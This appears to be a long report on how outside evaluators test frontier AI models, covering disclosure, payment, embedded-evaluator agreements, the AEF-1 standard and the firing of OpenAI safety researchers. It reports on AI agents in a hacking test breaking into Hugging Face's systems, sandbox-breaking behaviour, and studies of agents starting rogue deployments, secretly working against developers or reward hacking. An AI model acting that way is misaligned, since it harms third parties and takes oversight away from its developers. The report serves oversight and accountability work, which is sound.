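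OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check facts. Both aims are reasonable, because evaluators learn about safeguards that criminals want to defeat and products that rivals want to copy, and they can misunderstand a system after only a few days with it. But the excerpt on publication doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusal or set a deadline for a reply, though the full contracts may. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after its review. These show that evaluators can get approval, but not how many other reports OpenAI blocked, delayed or changed.

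OpenAI has even more control over its system cards, and told the Future of Life Institute that it had the final say over their contents. Sometimes it prints excerpts agreed on with the evaluator, and sometimes it writes its own summary of the findings and shows it to the evaluator before release. An evaluator that independently tests the public version after launch can publish without OpenAI's approval, but by then people are already using the model.

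### Who gets paid

OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation in the form of money, free use of its models, or both. Some, including METR, decline it. OpenAI also says that no payment depends on the results.

This policy rules out the crudest form of influence, a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still hope that a favourable report will bring another contract. Gujarat's factories had the same influence over their auditors because they could hire someone else next time. The policy is also general, so the reader of a particular report can't tell from it whether that evaluator accepted payment or how much it received.

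OpenAI gave a narrower description in July 2025, when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid private consultants "in some instances", again without making payment depend on their findings. By November it may have changed its practice or just described it more fully. The Frontier Model Forum lists finding a sustainable way to fund assessors among the problems the industry still has to solve.

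### What reaches the system card

OpenAI's recent system cards name many of the outside testers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate, short sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Apollo's section on alignment fits on one page, in a chapter of more than 20 pages.

The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers testing by at least four outside organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that their results did not all agree. Sequitur Research found large improvements in the model's biological abilities, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. On hacking, UK AISI placed the model among the most capable, but Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. A summary of what "external experts" found could easily have hidden this disagreement. Because OpenAI names the testers, readers can see it and look for differences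 in method that might explain it.

The card's layout also suggests that OpenAI based its formal judgment of the model's biology risk on tests other than the outside ones. The section numbers that Mowshowitz cites place SecureBio and Sequitur under "Additional informational assessments", while the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether the model had reached its High or Critical danger levels in biology have their own headings. The outside findings may still have influenced the decision.

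UK AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gave METR an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. That probably made METR's test more cautious. If the early version had been weaker, the test could have missed a danger, so a model card needs to state which version each tester received as well as the tester's name.

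Evaluators' own records can fill gaps in the system cards. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 pieces of work for system cards since August 2024: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Each entry gives the date, the topics and a main finding. According to the entry for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. A reader who saw only Apollo's name might assume that it had found the model safe. The list is incomplete, however. Its latest entry is for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, but Apollo also contributed to the GPT-6 Astra card in September.

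The table below combines what developers and testers have disclosed about one model from each of five companies. The models differ in age, so the table is not a ranking of the companies today.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Payment | Time and access | Tester's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio, Sequitur Research, UK AISI and Irregular | Offered to all testers as general policy | SecureBio gives its dates and the versions it tested | SecureBio links to its full report |
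| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design | METR accepts none | METR had an early version | METR's October report estimates the effect of a different internal model |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed outside groups | Paid, but Google gives no amounts | Several weeks, with the option to turn off filters | Google summarises the groups' findings |
| Meta, Muse Spark (May 2026) | Apollo Research | Absent from Apollo's entry | Apollo's entry gives only the topics | One sentence on Apollo's website |
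| xAI, model in the July 2025 survey | None before release | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Some of the most useful details in the table come from the testers. SecureBio supplied the dates for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Apollo described its work for Meta. An evaluator's right to publish is therefore especially valuable when the developer's card is brief.

The xAI row comes from the company's answer when the Future of Life Institute asked whether it commissioned independent tests for dangerous abilities before release. That answer is old for this field, and xAI may well have changed its practice since. METR now lists xAI among the companies that have given it access to models and free tokens.

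System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026, correcting some health scores and explaining the limits of its alignment tests more fully, and listed the changes at the top. If a developer later rewords its summary of an evaluator's findings, readers can compare it with the evaluator's separate report, and a public change log makes the rewording easier to spot.

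The same few evaluators may have to test several models at once. UK AISI tested both Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days apart, according to the release dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If developers published the hours each evaluator spent, it would help readers distinguish a thorough test from one that a busy team had to rush.

### Testers without names

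Google's 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models described its outside testing in some detail but did not name the testers or explain why their names were withheld. Google did explain why it had chosen these groups, which it described as civil society and commercial organisations with expertise in subjects such as hacking and weapons. It said that it had paid them and that they had chosen their own methods and written their reports independently. They tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the final version.

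Because Google didn't name the groups, readers couldn't check whether a group had the expertise Google described, had other business with Google, or had criticised its models elsewhere. They also couldn't ask the group whether Google's summary was fair. Google disclosed more in the report about the groups' pay than about their identities, the reverse of many system cards.

Google was more forthcoming that November, when it announced Gemini 3. It named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the organisations that had assessed the model, and said that UK AISI had received early access. Google could evidently name some testers and still meet its security and commercial needs, at least for that model.

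Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google emphasised its work with the US government on screening and testing Gemini 4 Carbon before its November 2026 release. The US centre no longer publishes assessments, so readers have to rely on what Google chooses to disclose.

In July 2025, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them. It gave no reason for this preference. The terms it reported included more than three weeks of access, no limits on the number of requests, and, for at least some evaluators, the right to publish without its approval. These are better terms than OpenAI reported in the same survey, but outsiders cannot confirm them without knowing who the evaluators are.

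Developers can also leave testers unnamed in the part of a system card that most people read. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. It adds that "external testing" produced consistent findings but doesn't name the tester there, though doing so would take only a few words. Readers in a hurry are reassured by an outside opinion without being able to judge how much it is worth.

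### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI wrote that it had since introduced strict controls on training and evaluations to fix the weaknesses the incident exposed.

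Because a test can itself cause harm, accidents like this give outsiders a new reason to ask who built the test environment, who watched the model and who was responsible for raising the alarm. A developer that only names its evaluator leaves these questions open, because it may have run the evaluator's test on its own computers or let the evaluator run everything.

Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, is a useful example because it specialises in hacking. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that Pattern Labs had tested whether o3 could avoid detection, attack a simulated network and exploit software flaws. OpenAI later listed a report by Irregular on GPT-5 among those published after its review, and Irregular was testing OpenAI's models again in November 2026. The public therefore knows who the firm is, what it tests and some of what it has found. To judge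 responsibility for an accident, people would also need to know how the firm's contract with OpenAI divided the work of isolating and monitoring the model.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and studied the AI agents that the companies used internally instead of waiting for a product launch. It asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

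Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report runs to more than 300 pages.

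The companies could withhold facts but had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions after reading their comments. METR regards this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. Without a veto over the text, a company can still make an unwelcome conclusion harder to check by withholding confidential information, but it cannot stop the evaluator from publishing that conclusion.

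METR acknowledges that any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after reading a worrying private report, the public would still have seen a list of four participants. METR offered this exit partly to preserve its working relationships with developers.

Companies could also remove or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report states that, apart from the cases it notes, nothing important to the conclusions is missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on this. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note, and that it was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions.

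METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. It lists these omissions among the effects of its need for good relationships, though any careful editor might have done the same. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the risk across the four companies than about which of them is safest, and a customer or regulator would often want to know the latter.

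METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date. METR's access supports a strong claim of this kind. But in the study, METR writes that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and asks for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public in future rounds. It tentatively planned the next round for late 2026.

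## What do the embedded evaluator agreements of 2026 make public?

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside a developer for a period and use its internal systems. They can read training records and question engineers, whereas most outside testers can only test a nearly finished model. They also depend on the developer for more, including laptops and building access, so the terms of their stay matter a great deal.

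On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host such evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few organisations control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

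Neither company appears to have published a complete contract, so the public knows the terms mainly from announcements and press reports.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. When Anthropic announced the deal on 18 September, it said that it would pay for Accenture's work directly but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or ...". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Readers can't tell from that figure what Anthropic will pay for any one assessment.

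In September, Anthropic said embedded specialists from Accenture would have access "comparable to an employee's" and could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, though the exact details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Four weeks later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were embedded at the company. It said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. So in mid-October, Accenture did not yet have the access Anthropic had described.

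Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

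SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. A trial period is sensible for a company with secrets to protect, but it gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while judging Anthropic's work.

METR's team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague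 who works on alignment risks. METR keeps the team's work separate, even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted information. METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic describes a broader right to redact any non-public information. That assessment may have been done under different terms, or the categories may be wider than "narrow" suggests. Readers can't tell which without the list of categories.

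In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reports that it had seen a version of Anthropic's risk report containing five passages that the public version left out. METR also tries to mark every place where its conclusions rely on non-public evidence. Such a precise account of redactions can be very useful because it shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust, even though they still can't check the evidence.

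The two main partners, METR and Accenture, are funded very differently. METR is using its own money, and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although according to Clubic, Anthropic requires that evaluators not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole is probably too large to depend on one client, but its Faculty business might not be.

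Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law appears to require it to keep METR.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, the same week California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

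The table below uses Transluce's own terms for its agreement and, for the others, accounts by Zvi Mowshowitz, Mother Jones and UA.News (*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). A dash marks a term not found in these accounts, though the evaluators' full announcements may include some of the missing terms.

| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
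| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers | What happens inside models during training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Four months | — | — | Six weeks |
| Number of staff | Six | — | — | — |
| Payment | — | — | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
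| Access | Code, training data and results, written reasoning, intermediate versions of models | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, their written reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Who approves the evaluator's staff | — | — | — | OpenAI |
| Employees the evaluator can interview | Those OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | — | — | Those OpenAI approves |
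| Redactions OpenAI can request | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Information from employees needs confirmation | — | — | No results on internal-only models |
| Route for disputes | — | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |

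Some of the dashes may stand for undisclosed terms similar to Transluce's. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves the evaluators' staff "in many cases", which suggests that it does so for others besides Transluce.

METR's column has large gaps, even though METR is usually open about its work. OpenAI says METR will study a single run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. But OpenAI describes the conditions only as "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no post on the terms of its work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. However, METR had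 said that its report on the Anthropic work would describe the scope, access and other limitations, so readers may get those terms along with the findings.

Goodfire's role is the least like an outside inspection. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve OpenAI's models, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

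Goodfire also has an unusually large conflict of interest. According to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. OpenAI might still want to buy it, which gives Goodfire a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire could instead lead it to favor Anthropic. Disclosing only Goodfire's name and task would reveal neither tie.

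#### OpenAI's protocol

OpenAI said it had developed protocols for embedded work with the assessors' input and was sharing them to encourage debate about common norms. Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro reports what they require on three subjects that bear directly on independence:

- **Conflict disclosures:** which financial and personal ties an assessor must declare, and to whom.
- **Cool-off periods:** how long an assessor must wait before taking a job at the company it assessed, or before assessing a former employer.
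- **Responsible disclosure periods:** how long an assessor must give OpenAI to fix a weakness before publishing it.

Transluce's terms partly cover the first of these, since they let OpenAI screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest. But OpenAI has little reason to screen strictly for conflicts that favour it, which are mainly a problem for the public. A cooling-off rule would also need to cover job discussions, like those between Anthropic and a member of METR's team this autumn.

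### Transluce's terms in detail

Transluce published its terms on 13 November, about three weeks before its staff were due to start. Readers of the final report will therefore be able to see whether the arrangement changed.

Transluce will study the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended). So it will judge whether the tests are good enough, rather than whether a particular model is safe.

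Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, so it has no fee to lose. It receives in-kind support from OpenAI but does not disclose its value. That omission is fairly minor, because the support is equipment for the assessment itself, and Transluce could hardly study OpenAI's internal models without it.

Each embedded staff member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This power could let OpenAI turn away a tough critic, though any company would want some say over who handles its secrets. Transluce promises to report refused requests for access, but it does not promise to report refused staff.

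The promise about access may be the most useful term. Transluce starts with an agreed set of models, tests, transcripts and safety documents, and can ask for more as it goes. OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether Transluce overlooked a question or OpenAI prevented it from investigating, which they usually can't tell about a tester and developer from an ordinary system card.

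Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts contain a similar restriction.

Suppose one of OpenAI's tests catches 95 of 100 deceptive answers from a released model but only 60 of 100 from an internal one. Transluce could publish the 95% but not the 60%, which would make the test look much better than it is. Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but Transluce mentions this right only in connection with redactions, so it may not be able to warn readers about the unpublished result. The published terms also don't explain what happens if OpenAI later releases the internal model.

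The 60% would still reach some people with authority over OpenAI. Transluce will give a complete, unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce first takes disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve them, it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

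This gives OpenAI's managers a reason not to hide bad results behind redactions, since the directors will see them anyway. It does less for the public, because Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to respond publicly or to explain its decision if it sides with the company.

### Apollo and attestation

Apollo's assessment is longer and tests four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that tough tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Each will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

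OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. It can also redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it dislikes the finding. These limits are good but hard to enforce, because almost any embarrassing internal record is also confidential.

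Apollo can explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The right Transluce describes covers only the effect on its conclusions. The difference could matter because a redaction can leave a conclusion unchanged while removing all the evidence for it. In that case, Apollo could tell readers that it stands by the conclusion but that they cannot check it.

Apollo's agreement also lets it publish information from OpenAI employees only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. If Apollo found the gap in OpenAI's records, it could report it, subject to redaction. If it couldn't get the records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could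 not publish the engineer's claim, but it could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and publishing their unconfirmed remarks could do unfair damage. But OpenAI controls both ways of confirming a claim. It decides whether to attest, and it has limited Apollo's access to agreed claims and particular models and periods. If the relevant records fall outside those limits, Apollo may know about a problem but be able to tell the public only that something is missing. Even that is valuable, because readers would judge a report with six declined attestations very differently from one with none.

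### Complaints about access

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether OpenAI's first agreements are a step towards Altman's pledge or a retreat from it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said employees are valuable to outsiders because they "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

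Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. METR had argued that independent experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

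Another gap is that, according to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic named such checks as one of the purposes of embedding when it announced the Accenture deal. An evaluator could do excellent work on one training run at OpenAI without learning whether the company had skipped a promised safety review.

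OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

The assessors will see more than OpenAI's earlier outside testers did. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site over three visits and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Apollo's six people will have four months. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's task extremely narrow but considered the four projects a reasonable first step. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in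 early 2027, with more models and deeper access, but the details are not final. If it goes ahead on those terms, OpenAI's description of the first phase will look fair.

### Complaints about disclosure

Giving assessors more access would not by itself give the public more information, because an assessor that could read every Slack message might still have to leave the important ones out of its report.

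The published terms at OpenAI and Anthropic differ less on publication rights than on access. METR at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, can all reach their own conclusions and comment publicly on redactions, and both companies can remove evidence. OpenAI adds further limits on employees' statements in its agreement with Apollo and on internal-only models in its agreement with Transluce.

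Shortly before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

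The limit on internal-only models is probably the hardest to defend in full. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and some of those models may never be released. Technical details could help a competitor, but a result such as how often a test missed deception would usually reveal much less about how OpenAI built the model.

The evaluators' terms also differ, and Mother Jones criticizes OpenAI for this. Different tasks may well need different terms. For example, Goodfire's work on the internals of models could expose more trade secrets than Transluce's review of tests. Readers could judge whether the differences were justified if the terms were public, but they mostly can't yet do so for Goodfire and METR.

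OpenAI answers complaints about disclosure partly by pointing to the attestation process, which it describes as a way for assessors to get statements about things they have learned informally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued, according to Mowshowitz, that the structure still makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, about six weeks before it announced the four agreements. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

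Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

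OpenAI gave a different account. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired no one for raising safety concerns. It later referred to a further breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned in their statements, but did not publicly say what it was.

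Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have legitimate reasons not to, since the details could concern private employment matters or the secrets it says the researchers mishandled. But without those details, the researchers can't easily rebut the accusation. Balesni invited OpenAI to raise its specific concerns with them directly.

On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. They also warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

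Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. They found several new ones. In November METR was one of the four assessors, although its task was narrower than it had wanted.

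Balesni also saw some of the negotiations over outside access during his last week at the company. He wrote that evaluators were bargaining for small improvements, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

The warning about colleagues falling silent could matter for the new assessments even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely correct, because Apollo's work depends partly on employees who are willing to talk. Those employees know that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact, that he says it was over how he communicated with METR, and that OpenAI has not publicly explained exactly where he crossed a line. Some may say as little as possible, and an employee who never speaks leaves no redaction or declined attestation for Apollo to report.

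## What rules do evaluators set for themselves?

Each embedded evaluator negotiated its own terms with Anthropic or OpenAI, but some evaluators also follow shared rules. The main shared rules come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Its standard, AEF-1, covers independent testing by outside organisations in general, and its open letter of 18 September 2026 adds conditions for embedded evaluators.

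*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND were among the Forum's founding members and that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The first version of AEF-1 dates from December 2025. The first author of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is Conrad Stosz, who is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum. Its other authors include staff of METR and SecureBio. The authors therefore knew the work well, but they were writing rules for their own employers and had some reason to avoid rules that those employers could not meet.

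### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its practical conditions. The evaluator needs at least open-ended access to the model, so it can ask its own questions, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

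Section 2 of the standard contains the clauses on independence, several of which Bak-Coleman quotes. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An ordinary testing fee would probably not breach this clause, but supplying most of an evaluator's income might.

The general disclosure rule in Section 2.4 is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The section also includes more specific questions, such as whether a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator can answer yes to such a question and still comply, as long as it tells readers.

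AEF-1 ends with a checklist that restates its conditions as questions, which the evaluator answers itself. METR has published completed checklists, and Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The checklist makes reports easier to compare. However, no outside body appears to verify the answers, so an evaluator that answered falsely would mainly risk its reputation.

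In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Developers, or vendors they choose, do most of the testing before a model's release. The federation overstates this when it says that safety claims still depend entirely on such tests, since evaluators also test public models without being chosen by developers.

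Before AEF-1, *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed 28 earlier works and proposed a standard checklist for what evaluators report. The checklist covers, among other things, who the auditor is, what resources it had and how others reviewed its work. Developers could add this information to their existing system cards. The main difference is that an audit card only describes the conditions of a test, while AEF-1 also sets minimum conditions. An evaluator with two days and a weak version of the model could fill in an audit card honestly but would have trouble meeting AEF-1.

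### The September letter

The Forum published its letter six days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators. The letter's main request is that all frontier developers take in embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Leaders of Transluce and other evaluators also signed. These leaders have a stake in the request, but many of the academic signatories have no obvious stake in it.

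AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter than AEF-1 on several subjects:

| Subject | AEF-1 | The September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | The developer whose system it tests must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake | No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator |
| Payment | The ban on financial control sets an upper limit | No payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with frontier developers |
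| Employment | The evaluator says whether its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The evaluator discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest in general |
| Access | Open-ended queries at least, and ideally the model's internals | Equivalent to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments |
| Control of the report | The evaluator decides on scope, methods and presentation | Full editorial control, with time-limited redactions to protect a short list of interests |

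The letter also asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Developers should not punish them for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a dispute.

Under these conditions a developer can pay its evaluator, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The condition about other business is harder for large firms to meet. Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture on the day the Forum published the letter. The two companies had set up a joint business group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. On a plain reading, that is significant commercial business with the company Accenture will assess. Accenture never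 agreed to the letter's conditions, but Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows that the conditions have little force.

Members of the Forum have also accepted less than the letter asks for. In November, Transluce agreed to a pilot at OpenAI that gives it much less access than an employee has. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, which covers much more than the letter's list. Stosz therefore chairs the Forum, which calls the letter's conditions a minimum, while his employer, Transluce, works under weaker ones. Transluce may have judged that a limited pilot was better than none, and it published the terms, so readers can compare them with the letter's. But if the Forum's leading members treat the minimum as a goal, developers have little reason to treat it as a requirement.

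### How four evaluators handle developers' money

Neither document settles who should pay for evaluations. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Evaluators have given different answers.

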